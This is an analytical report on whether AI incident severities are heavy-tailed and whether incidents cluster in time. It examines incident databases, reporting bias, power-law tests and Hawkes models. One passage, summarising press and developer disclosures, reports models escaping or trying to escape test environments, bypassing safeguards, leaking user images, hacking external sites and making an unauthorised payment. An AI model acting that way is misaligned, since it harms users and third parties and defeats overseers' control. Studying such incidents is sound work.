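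The number of entries in an incident database can differ greatly from the number of cases they cover. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) had a language model search the AIID for entries about chatbots encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users who sought support. The model also estimated how many such conversations each entry covered. It found two entries covering an estimated two cases for 2024, and 12 entries covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases for 2025. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold.

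Six of the 12 entries concerned individual people and three described safety tests. The other three were composites, including one based on an OpenAI statement about user numbers, and presumably account for most of the total. Mengesha and colleagues treat such totals as a lower bound on the real harm, but that bound is itself uncertain by a factor of 11.

Each return in a financial series covers the same length of time. A few annual returns mixed into a daily series would look like days with extreme price moves. An incident entry that covers a whole population can distort severity data in the same way. Splitting that entry into individual cases would replace one extreme value with thousands of entries of size one. An analyst therefore has to decide what counts as a single incident before fitting any distribution, because that decision can create or remove a heavy tail.

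### MIT's five levels of severity

The AIID does not give a comparable size for each incident, so researchers have added ratings. The most detailed come from the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* divides harm into 13 types, such as physical harm, property damage, financial loss and violations of human rights. For each type, a language model reads the reports of an incident and assigns one of five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic. Negligible also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. The scale leaves out diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as worker displacement.

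MIT describes the model's agreement with a consensus of human experts as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts. But we could not estimate a tail exponent even from perfect ratings on this scale, because the levels only rank incidents. With α = 2, for instance, incidents ten times as large are a hundred times as rare, and applying this to the ratings requires knowing how many times worse a Severe incident is than one at the level below.

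Suppose that 10% of incidents reach the second level or higher, 1% reach the third, 0.1% the fourth and 0.01% the fifth. These invented shares fit a light-tailed exponential exactly. They also fit a power law with any exponent, if the boundaries between the levels lie in the right places:

| Share of incidents above the boundary | Boundary under an exponential (mean 1) | Boundary under a power law, α = 2 | Boundary under a power law, α = 1 |
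|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 100 | 10,000 |

If the severity levels had numerical boundaries, such as numbers of deaths, the four shares would give four points on the survival function, enough for a rough slope. The top level would still pool everything beyond the last boundary, the part of the range that matters most for a tail, so an incident just over that boundary and one a thousand times worse would get the same rating.

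The 13 types of harm also have no common unit. The scale doesn't establish that a Severe financial loss is as bad as a Severe physical injury, or how many lost dollars equal one violation of someone's rights. One incident can cause several types of harm, so adding the counts for each type would count some incidents more than once. One of MIT's charts sorts incidents by their highest rating in any type, which avoids double counting but assumes the levels are equivalent across types.

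Taking the highest rating also increases the effect of rating errors. If the model wrongly gave a high rating 1% of the time for each of the 13 types of harm, and the errors were independent, about 12% of harmless incidents would get at least one high rating, compared with just under 10% if there were ten types. MIT started with ten types and added three (psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse), so a change in the list could by itself make the incidents look more severe.

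The choice of scale can even reverse the order of incidents. Abraham and colleagues analysed the severity of 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID using another MIT rating, which measures impact on national security. Of these, 33 were in the lowest level, 39 in the next, three in the third and none in the fourth. The three highest-rated incidents were a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi dragging a pedestrian. The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 were rated lower. Abraham and colleagues recognise that the rating seems to capture regulatory or societal impact instead of physical harm, and recommend the injury scales that road-safety agencies use.

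### The AIID against California's collision reports

The California reports are a rare check on the AIID because they do not depend on what journalists find interesting. Abraham and colleagues compared the two sources month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. They give the overlap as 85 months, although those dates span only 74.

The AIID recorded zero to four autonomous-vehicle incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123. Shifting one series relative to the other by up to six months, to allow for late news coverage, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

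They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and trend of the counts. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when 9.7% would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was therefore

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

This is close to no agreement, but part of the disagreement was unavoidable. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that the DMV series never entered, so they could not match. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months. The AIID also includes events outside California and some that were not collisions, such as the allegations against Tesla, so even a perfect news-based record would not have matched the DMV's exactly.

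The clearest evidence against using the AIID counts is what happened after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Cruise suspended its operations, which took one of the largest fleets off the road, and its collision reports fell from six to eight a month to near zero. Over the same period, the AIID count of vehicle incidents rose because the press was covering the story.

The AIID lists 75 vehicle incidents worldwide over more than a decade, less than a tenth of the 793 Californian reports, so most collisions evidently never enter it. However, this compares the number of incidents, not their severity, so the AIID could still capture nearly all fatal crashes and miss mainly minor ones.

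### How selective recording changes the exponent

Suppose that true severities follow a power law from size 1 upward,

S(x) = x^(−α),

so that their density is α · x^(−α−1). Let the chance that an incident enters the record grow with its size until it reaches certainty at some size c:

p(x) = (x/c)^g for x < c, and p(x) = 1 for x ≥ c.

The density of recorded severities is proportional to the true density multiplied by the chance of being recorded. Below c this gives

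x^(−α−1) · x^g = x^(−(α−g)−1),

which is the density of a power law with exponent α − g, provided that g is less than α. The record makes the tail look heavier than it is, because it has lost more of the small incidents than of the large ones. Above c the true exponent returns.

Take α = 2, g = 0.5 and c = 10,000. The smallest incidents then have a 1% chance of entering the record, and those of size 100 have a 10% chance. Out of a million true incidents, the expected numbers are:

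| Incidents larger than | True number | Recorded number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 13,333 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 422 |
| 100 | 100 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.4 |

Each tenfold increase in size divides the true number of incidents by 100 but the recorded number by only about 32 (10^1.5). The estimator that Ratliff-Crain applied to returns would therefore give an exponent of about 1.5 instead of 2. The true exponent would show only above size 10,000, where the record is complete, but a million incidents would produce an expected 0.01 cases that large, so there may be no data in that range.

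The error matters most when the true exponent is close to a boundary such as 1, below which the mean is infinite. If α is 1.3 and g is 0.5, the true mean is finite, but the recorded exponent is 0.8. Journalists' preference for large incidents might therefore lead an analyst to conclude that the risk has no finite average loss, and perhaps that it is uninsurable.

A partial correction can be worse than none. In the example, the recorded data imply about 0.4 incidents larger than 1,000, when the true figure is 1. If an analyst learns that the record contains only one incident in 75 and multiplies the total by 75, but keeps the exponent of 1.5, the estimate becomes 32. This is too high because the missing incidents were mostly small, and the correction spreads them over all sizes.

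The record alone is not enough to estimate the size of the bias. An observed exponent of 1.5 is consistent with α = 2 and g = 0.5, with α = 1.5 and no size bias, and with many other pairs. To estimate g, researchers would need a nearly complete list of incidents that includes a measure of size, such as collision reports that record injuries. They could then calculate what fraction of the incidents at each size also appears in the AIID. The monthly comparison by Abraham and colleagues does not provide these fractions.

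The value of g may not always be positive. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events with English-language coverage, and too few harms that are slow, widely spread or built into a system. For a dramatic harm such as a crash, coverage probably grows with the number of victims. But a harm spread thinly over millions of people may be less likely to enter the record than one that ruins a single life. In that case, g is negative and the recorded tail is lighter than the true one.

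Selective recording can only remove incidents, so the recorded number above any size never exceeds the true number. If the true tail is light, the recorded tail must eventually be light too. If true severities are lognormal and the chance of recording an incident of size x grows as x^g over the whole range, recorded severities are also lognormal. Multiplying the density by x^g raises the mean of log severity from μ to μ + gσ² but leaves its standard deviation σ, and so the shape of the distribution, unchanged. With σ = 2 and g = 0.5, the median recorded incident is about seven times as large as the median of all incidents.

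This makes the evidence for a heavy tail stronger than the evidence for any particular exponent. But the argument assumes that the recorded sizes are correct. If true sizes have a light tail but their estimates contain lognormal multiplicative errors, the estimated sizes will have a heavy tail. Such estimates can be very uncertain. The 12 chatbot entries for 2025, for example, cover an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Combining many separate harms in one entry can also produce a heavy tail, for the reason described earlier.

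### Thresholds and delays

A sharp reporting threshold does less damage than a gradual increase in coverage. If a regulator records every incident above size u and none below it, then

P(X > x | X > u) = (x/u)^(−α),

and the exponent is unchanged. The analyst only has to start the fit at u or higher.

Combining sources with different thresholds brings the bias back. Suppose one source covers a fifth of all incidents and records everything above size 1, while another covers the other four-fifths but records only incidents above size 10. With α = 2, a thousand incidents include 990 between sizes 1 and 10 and ten larger ones. The combined record contains 198 of the smaller incidents and all ten of the larger ones. On a log-log plot, a line through the recorded counts above size 1 (208) and above size 10 (ten) gives an α of 1.32 instead of 2. Merging news databases with legally required reports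 could easily produce this pattern, since laws tend to require reports only of serious incidents.

Reporting delays leave the most recent data incomplete. For vehicle incidents, Abraham and colleagues found an average of 170 days between an incident and its report. A lognormal distribution described these delays better than an exponential, and its fitted parameters imply a median of only about 17 days. Most reports appear quickly but a few appear very late, so the delays are also heavy-tailed.

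For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7% of incidents entered the record within four months. These figures may understate the delays, because a 2024 incident that takes several years to be reported is not in the database yet. Delays that long were common for deepfakes before 2019. Abraham and colleagues corrected their recent counts using the delays they had observed, multiplying the latest month's count by as much as five. This method can account for similar reporting delays, but not for harms that nobody has discovered.

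Even the dates of old incidents are often uncertain. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to company filings. They could date 1,036 of them by when the harm began, but had to use the date listed in a database for the other 865. An incident's severity can also change as victims come forward or courts award damages. If large harms take longer to establish than small ones, the newest part of a record will lack them and its tail will look too light. If large harms reach the press sooner, that tail will look too heavy.

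### What companies disclose and what they hold

Companies often know about incidents before journalists do, so their legal filings could be a second source. In the United States, listed companies must tell investors about risks and events that a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla took 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and could match 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after the incident.

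The companies' filings described only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, in enough detail to identify them. For another three, the filings mentioned a lawsuit or other legal consequence but too little about the incident to identify it. For 278, they contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they contained nothing relevant. Chincholikar and Chawla read in full all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosure that their search had missed.

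Only four of the 307 AIID incidents in the sample appear in the filings, so the filings are unlikely to contain many incidents that the AIID misses and can't fill its gaps. These figures don't show how much the public record itself misses, since every incident in the sample came from the AIID. They also don't show that any company broke the law, because many of the incidents were probably too small to matter to investors.

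The few disclosures are still useful because some give a dollar loss: about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Losses like these appear in filings because they are large enough to affect the accounts, and the threshold presumably depends on the size of the company. Alphabet and Meta account for 167 of the 307 incidents, and either could absorb a loss that would dominate a smaller company's annual report. A set of dollar losses taken from filings would therefore be strongly biased toward large losses, with no single threshold for inclusion.

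Chincholikar and Chawla also tested whether companies were more likely to disclose severe incidents. They found some disclosure for two of 42 severe incidents, one of 50 moderate ones and four of 215 limited ones. With only seven disclosures in total, the test would have had a 23% chance of detecting a threefold difference between the severe and limited groups, so it remains unknown whether disclosure depends on severity.

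Disclosure clearly varies with the kind of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies mentioned the type of risk behind each incident in their filings, even in general terms. The companies did so for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

AI developers also know of many events that no public database contains. Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure came from unnamed sources, who said that it could grow much larger. It exceeds the 9,001 incidents in the three public databases combined, but it counts different things, including bypassed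 safeguards and both successful and failed attempts to escape from test environments. Some of the cases occurred in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test in which it could not complete the task any other way.

No published count shows how many of these events caused harm. According to Mills, most were not known to have caused any in the real world, but investigations were still under way, so they may not all have been harmless. A few had definite victims. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face hack the most severe incident the company had seen. If that remains true, OpenAI's most severe incident is already public, and most of those missing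 from the public record are small.

In that case, the missing events would greatly increase the number of incidents without changing the tail much. Adding 20,000 events of negligible severity to a database does not change the number above any high threshold, although it greatly reduces the share of events that are disasters. Most of the added events would probably not qualify as AI incidents under a definition that requires harm. The public databases contain few events of this kind, since MIT classifies only 2% of the AIID's incidents as occurring before an AI system's deployment.

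OpenAI has started to publish some of its cases. On 16 September 2026, its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary procedure for disclosing unwanted model behaviour, along with six reports. A month later there were 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) in Fortune. Most of the 19 incidents occurred in May or June. The four newest reports all described incidents from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of these until August or September. In one of the four, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it found during a test. OpenAI marked two of the four as critical, so even incidents that a developer considers serious can take months to be disclosed.

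Mandatory reporting may not make these records public either. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, but does not require anyone to combine or publish the reports. California's law on frontier AI, and a New York law that applies from 2027, cover only a handful of developers and only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. Neither requires public disclosure. Regulators may therefore have much better severity data than the researchers trying to estimate the tail.

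## Do AI incident severities have heavy tails?

People who write about AI risk often claim that AI harms have heavy tails, but most of their arguments concern how AI could cause harm, not how much harm past incidents caused. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a section of Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, warns that when tails are heavy (or "long"), rare extreme events can dominate the expected harm. It suggests asking whether a single event can grow. A shark can't usually attack many people at once, so the deadliest shark attacks account for a small share of all victims. A forest fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few fires may account for most of the area burned.

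AI incidents include both types. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian resembles the shark, because one car can injure only a few people. A flaw in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is more like the fire, since it can affect every conversation. A heavy tail is therefore plausible for widely shared software, but confirming it would require measuring incident severities.

In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2023) focuses on surprise rather than scale, arguing that AI harms can appear suddenly because AI capabilities often do. Kolt takes the term "black swan" from Taleb, who uses it for an extreme event that people did not expect but find easy to explain afterwards. The 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic are Kolt's examples of the damage that can follow when people ignore such events. The AI black swans in the paper are mostly scenarios, such as someone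 using drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons.

Unpredictability is different from a heavy tail, however. Earthquake energy has a heavy tail, yet people expect large earthquakes in California, and a new kind of harm can be surprising but small. Kolt gives a good reason to prepare for unprecedented harms, but a record of past incidents can't confirm that such harms are coming.

Other work derives the tail from a model or assumes its form. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) analyses models in which a fluctuating parameter pushes an AI system past a critical point, and works out when the resulting damage is heavy-tailed. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) takes a model of warehouse machinery and adds a small probability of an extreme failure, whose size follows a generalised Pareto distribution.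 Experts would choose the probability and the shape of the tail until data on AI failures are available.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance, reports that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest single-incident losses appear to be rising. It concludes that the loss distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. But the largest loss so far tends to rise as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution never changes. Under an exponential distribution, the expected largest loss is about 5.2 times the mean after 100 incidents and 9.8 times the mean after 10,000. Under a power law with α = 1.5, the same increase in incidents would multiply the typical largest loss by about 22. Rising record losses are therefore evidence of a heavy tail only if they rise faster than they would under a thin-tailed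 distribution, and checking this requires a list of losses.

### How to test for a power law

Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman set out the standard test in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2009). It has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold. For each candidate x_min, fit a power law to the observations at or above it and find the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. Keep the threshold that gives the smallest gap.
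2. Estimate the exponent from the observations above that threshold, using the maximum-likelihood formula that Ratliff-Crain applied to stock returns.
3. Test the fit. Simulate many data sets from the fitted model, repeat the first two steps on each, and count how often the simulated gap is larger than the real one. If this happens in 10% of simulations or fewer, reject the power law.
4. Fit other distributions to the same observations, above all the lognormal, and compare their likelihoods (the probability that each model gives to the data).

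A small sample will often pass the third step whatever its true distribution, which is why the fourth matters.

Many analysts skip most of this and look for a straight line on a log-log plot of the number of incidents above each size. Suppose that severities are lognormal, that the natural logarithm of severity has a standard deviation of 3, and that a record contains 2,000 incidents. If on average 100 of them exceed some size s, then on average one exceeds 139s. A straight line through those two points has a slope of −0.93, which suggests a power law with an infinite mean, although the true mean is finite.

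Halfway between the two points on the logarithmic scale, the line predicts 10 larger incidents and the lognormal predicts 13.6. Such a count varies by chance by about 3.7 in either direction, so noise can easily hide the bend. Each point on a survival plot also counts all the larger incidents, so neighbouring points share most of their data and the curve looks smoother than the data justify.

The Hill estimator is a close relative of the formula in the second step. It uses the k largest observations and takes the next largest as the threshold. With the observations in descending order, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ …, it is

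α̂ = k / Σ ln(x_i / x_{k+1}), summed over i = 1 to k.

If the tail follows a power law, the standard error is about α̂/√k, which is about 14% of the estimate when k is 50 and 32% when k is 10. Analysts usually plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a range where it is stable.

A cruder check is the largest event's share of the total, max(x_i) / Σ x_i. This share shrinks toward zero as incidents accumulate if the mean is finite, but not if α is below 1, when one event can account for much of the total harm however long the record is.

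### Ten invented losses

Suppose a record contains every loss above $1 million, and the ten losses, in millions, are 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2, 2.5, 3.5, 5, 10 and 40. Their natural logarithms add up to 11.55, so with the known threshold of 1, the estimated power-law exponent is 10/11.55 = 0.87. A power law has an infinite mean when its exponent is 1 or less. The table shows what happens if the largest loss is missing, and compares the power law with an exponential distribution that also starts at 1.

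| | All ten losses | Without the loss of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated exponent | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Rough 95% interval | 0.33 to 1.40 | 0.40 to 1.89 |
| Largest loss as a share of the total | 59% | 35% |
| Likelihood of the power law divided by that of the exponential | 104 | 1.3 |

Whether the estimated mean is finite depends on one event. Both intervals include 1, so ten losses are too few to show whether the true mean is finite. The Hill estimator with the five largest losses gives 0.79, which is close to 0.87, but the two figures aren't independent because both depend on the same loss of 40.

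The evidence against a light tail also depends on that loss. The power law fits about a hundred times better than the exponential when the loss is included, but the two fit almost equally well without it. This is a reason to check carefully that the event belongs in the data and that its size is right, but not to discard it, because a heavy tail consists of such events.

Even all ten losses are too few to distinguish a power law from a lognormal. A lognormal cut off at 1 fits only about 3% better than the power law, even with an extra parameter. Ten losses can thus favour a heavy tail over a light one without showing which heavy-tailed distribution is right.

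### RiskNet's exponent for press coverage

The largest AI incident collection with a published tail exponent measures the size of an incident by its news coverage, not its harm. For *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used language models to find reports of AI incidents in English and Chinese news archives and existing databases, then grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. The mean number of reports per incident is 4.87, with a standard deviation of 8.99. About 30% of incidents have only one report, and the largest has 151. *RiskNet* describes the distribution as heavy-tailed, with a fitted exponent of about 2.53.

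These counts are not Gaussian. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would give 29% of incidents a negative number of reports, and the largest incident would be 16 standard deviations above the mean. A geometric distribution (the whole-number counterpart of the exponential) with the same mean also fits poorly, because the expected number of incidents with 151 or more reports in a collection of this size would be 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

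Zhang and colleagues show the exponent, 2.53, on a plot of the survival function but do not specify whether it belongs to that function or to the density, whose exponent is one higher. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman use the density exponent. If RiskNet does too, the survival exponent α is 1.53 and the variance is infinite, but if 2.53 is the survival exponent, the variance is finite.

The published summary figures fit α = 1.53 better than α = 2.53. About 1,900 incidents have more than 20 reports. If their report counts followed a power law with α = 2.53 up to 151, the standard deviation for the whole collection could be at most about 8.5, and it would reach that only if every incident with 2 to 20 reports had exactly 2 or exactly 20. The actual figure is 8.99, which is easily possible with α = 1.53. This assumes the power law starts near 20 reports, because Zhang and colleagues give no threshold.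 RiskNet also reports no test of fit and no comparison with a lognormal, so it includes the second step of the test but not the third or fourth.

The software probably cut off the end of the tail as well. For each report, it retrieved the 150 most similar reports by full text and the 150 most similar by details of the event, then looked for matches among them. Zhang and colleagues chose 150 because even large incidents in their training data rarely had more than 40 or 50 reports. The largest incident in RiskNet has 151 reports, one more than each search could return. The two searches could find different reports, so 151 was not a strict limit, and Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the coincidence. But RiskNet has no incidents with more than 151 reports, whereas a power law that continued from 20 reports upward would predict about 90 if α is 1.53 and about 12 if α is 2.53.

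The rule for grouping reports matters even more. RiskNet adds a report to an incident only if it matches every report already there. In an early experiment, Zhang and colleagues let any chain of matches form one incident, and a single incident ended up with more than 260,000 reports. The stricter rule tends to split incidents instead, and it produced 476 from test data with 351 known incidents. The largest "incident" can therefore have 151 reports or nearly all the reports, depending on the rule.

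Even a perfect count of reports would not give the exponent for harm. Suppose that coverage grows as a power h of the harm. Then

reports ∝ harm^h implies α(harm) = h · α(reports).

If the number of reports is proportional to harm, harm has the same exponent as reports, 1.53. If ten times the harm only doubles the number of reports, h is 0.30 and the exponent for harm is 0.46, an extremely heavy tail. RiskNet contains no measure of harm, so it can't be used to estimate h. The number of reports also depends on fame and novelty, so its tail could be heavy even if every incident did the same harm.

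### Counts of people, deaths and money

The chatbot self-harm count by Mengesha and colleagues does concern harm, but almost all of the 10,014 to 110,025 cases estimated for 2025 come from two of the 12 entries, both composites. One is based on OpenAI's statement about its users. The other covers chatbot personas, on several platforms, that appeared designed to promote harms including suicide.

The apparent heavy tail, in which two entries outweigh the other ten by a factor of hundreds or thousands, disappears without the composites. Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD monitor and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed composites and duplicates, three incidents remained, with a total of four cases.

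Neither version describes the underlying harm well. Mengesha and colleagues used figures on chatbot use and on how often OpenAI's models responded badly to estimate that about 2.4 million US conversations met their definition in 2024, and about 4 million in 2025. That is a 1.7-fold increase, while the AIID total rose at least 5,000-fold. The jump in the AIID reflects what journalists and companies published in 2025 much more than a change in harm.

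The tail again depends on what counts as one incident. Counting conversations gives 4 million incidents of size one, while counting flaws in widely used models may give a few incidents, each with hundreds of thousands of cases. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to count flaws, because one release exposes every user to the same flaws. Each case is a bad response to someone at risk, which may or may not have led to an injury.

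Severity ratings cover more incidents but give even less information about the tail. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the ratings of 1,498 incidents in MIT's tracker as of June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) have a rating of 1 and ten (0.7%) have the top rating of 5. Either a heavy-tailed or an exponential distribution could produce this pattern because, as noted earlier, the rating levels have no numerical boundaries.

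Giudici and colleagues also calculate a Gini index, a measure of inequality, for each of ten types of harm. They apply it to the number of incidents at each severity level, so a high value means that most incidents have the same rating. To show that a few incidents did most of the harm, the index would have to be applied to the harm done by each incident. Environmental harm has the highest index, 0.4612, and their formula would give 0.4619 if every incident had the same environmental rating. The index is high because nearly all the environmental ratings are identical, and those ratings are low. An earlier page of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* lists only one incident with a direct environmental rating above negligible. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not by itself indicate greater severity.

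In Abraham and colleagues' data, 96% of vehicle incidents fall in the two lowest severity levels, but these are the national-security ratings described earlier, and deaths would be a better measure. The Tesla crash of 2016 and the Uber crash of 2018 each killed one person, and few plausible single-car crashes could kill more than ten.

The AIID's third entry is much deadlier. It covers the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 189 and 157 people after an automated flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down. MIT rates the entry 4 out of 5 for direct physical harm, a rating that Giudici and colleagues reproduce. If deaths per fatal incident followed an exponential distribution with a mean of five, the probability that a fatal incident would kill at least 157 people would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

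As with the loss of 40 in the invented example, one entry provides most of the evidence against a light tail, and its inclusion is open to question. The flight-control system followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so many people would not call it AI. The AIID's editors included it, but someone with a narrower definition would leave it out and get a much lighter tail.

Data on financial losses are even scarcer. The two losses from company filings, at Zillow and Cruise, are too few to estimate a distribution. Researchers who need a range of losses have taken one from other fields. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) checks its severity scale for AI agents against documented losses that run from small customer-service disputes to billion-dollar failures of payment systems. These losses show how large a loss from an automated system could be, but not how often losses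 of each size occur.

### Gaussian, exponential, lognormal or power law?

A Gaussian is a bad model for the severity of a single AI incident. Severity can't be negative, most incidents are small, and a few are far larger than the rest. But an exponential distribution has all of these features and a light tail, so rejecting the Gaussian doesn't show that severity has a heavy tail. Taleb's argument from a single extreme event has the same gap if the only candidates are a Gaussian and a power law.

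The total harm from many independent incidents approaches a Gaussian if the variance of severity is finite, but the approach can be very slow. Skewness, a measure of asymmetry, is 0 for a Gaussian and 2 for an exponential. If severities follow the lognormal used earlier to illustrate selective recording, with a standard deviation of 2 for log severity, the sum of 1,000 incidents still has a skewness of 13. Bringing it down to 1 would take about 170,000 incidents, whereas the three public databases together held 9,001 from more than a decade. Using a Gaussian to estimate annual harm would therefore require evidence that severities vary much less than in this example.

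There is good evidence against other light tails for AI incidents as a whole, though this is an inference and hasn't been formally tested. In an exponential distribution, the largest of 1,600 incidents is typically about 11 times the median. AI incidents vary more widely than that, from harm to one person to flaws that affect many thousands, and the aircraft crashes alone killed more than a hundred times as many people as a typical fatal car crash. Selective recording can exaggerate a heavy tail but can't create one from a light tail if the recorded sizes are right. The weak points in this argument are the sizes and the definitions, because most of the extremes come from composite entries and a few disputed cases.

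The inference also applies only to all incident types pooled together. Car crashes, plane crashes and chatbot failures have very different typical sizes, so pooling them would give a distribution that looks heavy-tailed over any range in the data even if each type had a light tail. In the same way, mixing calm and turbulent days produces heavy tails in returns even when every shock is Gaussian. A light tail is probably the better assumption for deaths in a crash of a single self-driving car, but not necessarily for deaths from a fault that affects a whole fleet at once.

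The AI data don't show whether severities follow a lognormal or a power law. RiskNet is the only one of these sources with a fitted exponent, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the fit with a lognormal. The choice makes a large difference beyond the range of the data. In the earlier example with 2,000 incidents, the power law and the lognormal give the same probability of exceeding size 139s, which one incident is expected to exceed. For an incident 100 times that size, the power law gives a probability about ten times as high as the lognormal does.

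By a rough power calculation, if severities are lognormal and the analyst uses the top 5% of them, a test would need about 500 incidents above the threshold, or 10,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the tail bends away from a power law. Each incident would also need a reliable size. The MIT export has fields for the number of people affected, which Giudici and colleagues did not analyse. With 1,498 incidents, the top 5% would contain only 75, enough to estimate an exponent to within about 12% if the tail is a power law, but not to establish that it is one.

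## Do AI incidents cluster in time as market volatility does?

The timing of AI incidents is harder to study than their size, partly because "clustering" can mean that many incidents occur within a few months, or that severe incidents come in runs, so that one large harm makes the next more likely to be large. Volatility clustering, strictly speaking, is about the size of price changes. A market has a price change every day, even if it is close to zero, but most days have no recorded AI incident of a given kind.

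Runs of severe incidents are the closest counterpart to volatility clustering. A rise in the number of incidents is more like a rise in the number of trades, which tends to accompany volatility but is a separate quantity. To look for these runs, researchers need the date and severity of every incident. Monthly totals of harm are not enough because they combine the number of incidents with their severity. If incidents go from one a month to ten a month, total harm rises and stays high even if each incident's severity is unrelated to that of the one before. The published evidence consists mostly of incident counts.

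### Poisson, negative binomial and self-exciting counts

The benchmark for counts is again the Poisson process. With an average of m incidents a month,

P(no incidents in a month) = e^(−m) and variance of the monthly count = m.

The usual model for overdispersed counts, whose variance is above the mean, is the negative binomial distribution. It lets the underlying rate vary from month to month, and gives

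variance = m + d · m²,

where d is a dispersion parameter and d = 0 gives the Poisson again. The order of the months plays no part in this formula. Shuffling them would leave the fitted distribution unchanged, so overdispersion means that counts are uneven but not necessarily that busy months come in runs.

In a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Daw and Pender (2020), in *An Ephemerally Self-Exciting Point Process*, list earthquake aftershocks, runs of financial transactions and viral posts among its applications. The rate at time t is

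λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − t_i), summed over all earlier events t_i,

where μ is a constant background rate and φ(s) is the extra rate that remains at a time s after an event. The area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. Those events can trigger others, so each background event leads to an average of 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) events, including itself. If n is 0.5, half of all events are triggered and the long-run rate is twice the background rate. According to *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014), every such family of events eventually dies out if n is below 1, whereas above 1 a single event can start an endless one.

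Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, derived a simple estimate that needs only the mean and variance of the counts:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance).

The counts have to cover windows much longer than the triggering effect lasts, or the estimate will be too low. The formula also turns any overdispersion into a branching ratio, whether or not one event triggered another.

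### Self-driving cars: 75 incidents in 128 months

Abraham and colleagues counted AIID incidents by month for autonomous vehicles and for deepfakes. The vehicle series has 75 incidents in the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025, or 0.586 a month. A Poisson process with this constant rate would leave e^(−0.586) = 56% of months empty, or about 71 months. In the actual series, 73 months (57%) were empty, which is within the chance variation of about three months either way.

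The variance leads to a similar conclusion. In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues report a monthly mean of 0.62, slightly above 0.586, presumably because they adjusted the latest months for late reports. The variance is 0.75, so the variance-to-mean ratio is 1.21, which a Poisson series of this length would reach or exceed about 5% of the time. Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula gives a branching ratio of 0.09, so if triggering acted within a month, at most about one incident in eleven would be a consequence of another. Growth in the incident rate explains some of the excess variance. In Abraham and colleagues' regression, the expected count rises by 44% every 37 months, which would add about 0.08 to the variance-to-mean ratio without any triggering.

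The vehicle ratio is slightly below the range of 1.28 to 1.92 that Ratliff-Crain's team found for large one-minute returns, which occurred about 0.3 times per window on average. The comparison is loose because the vehicle count includes incidents of every size.

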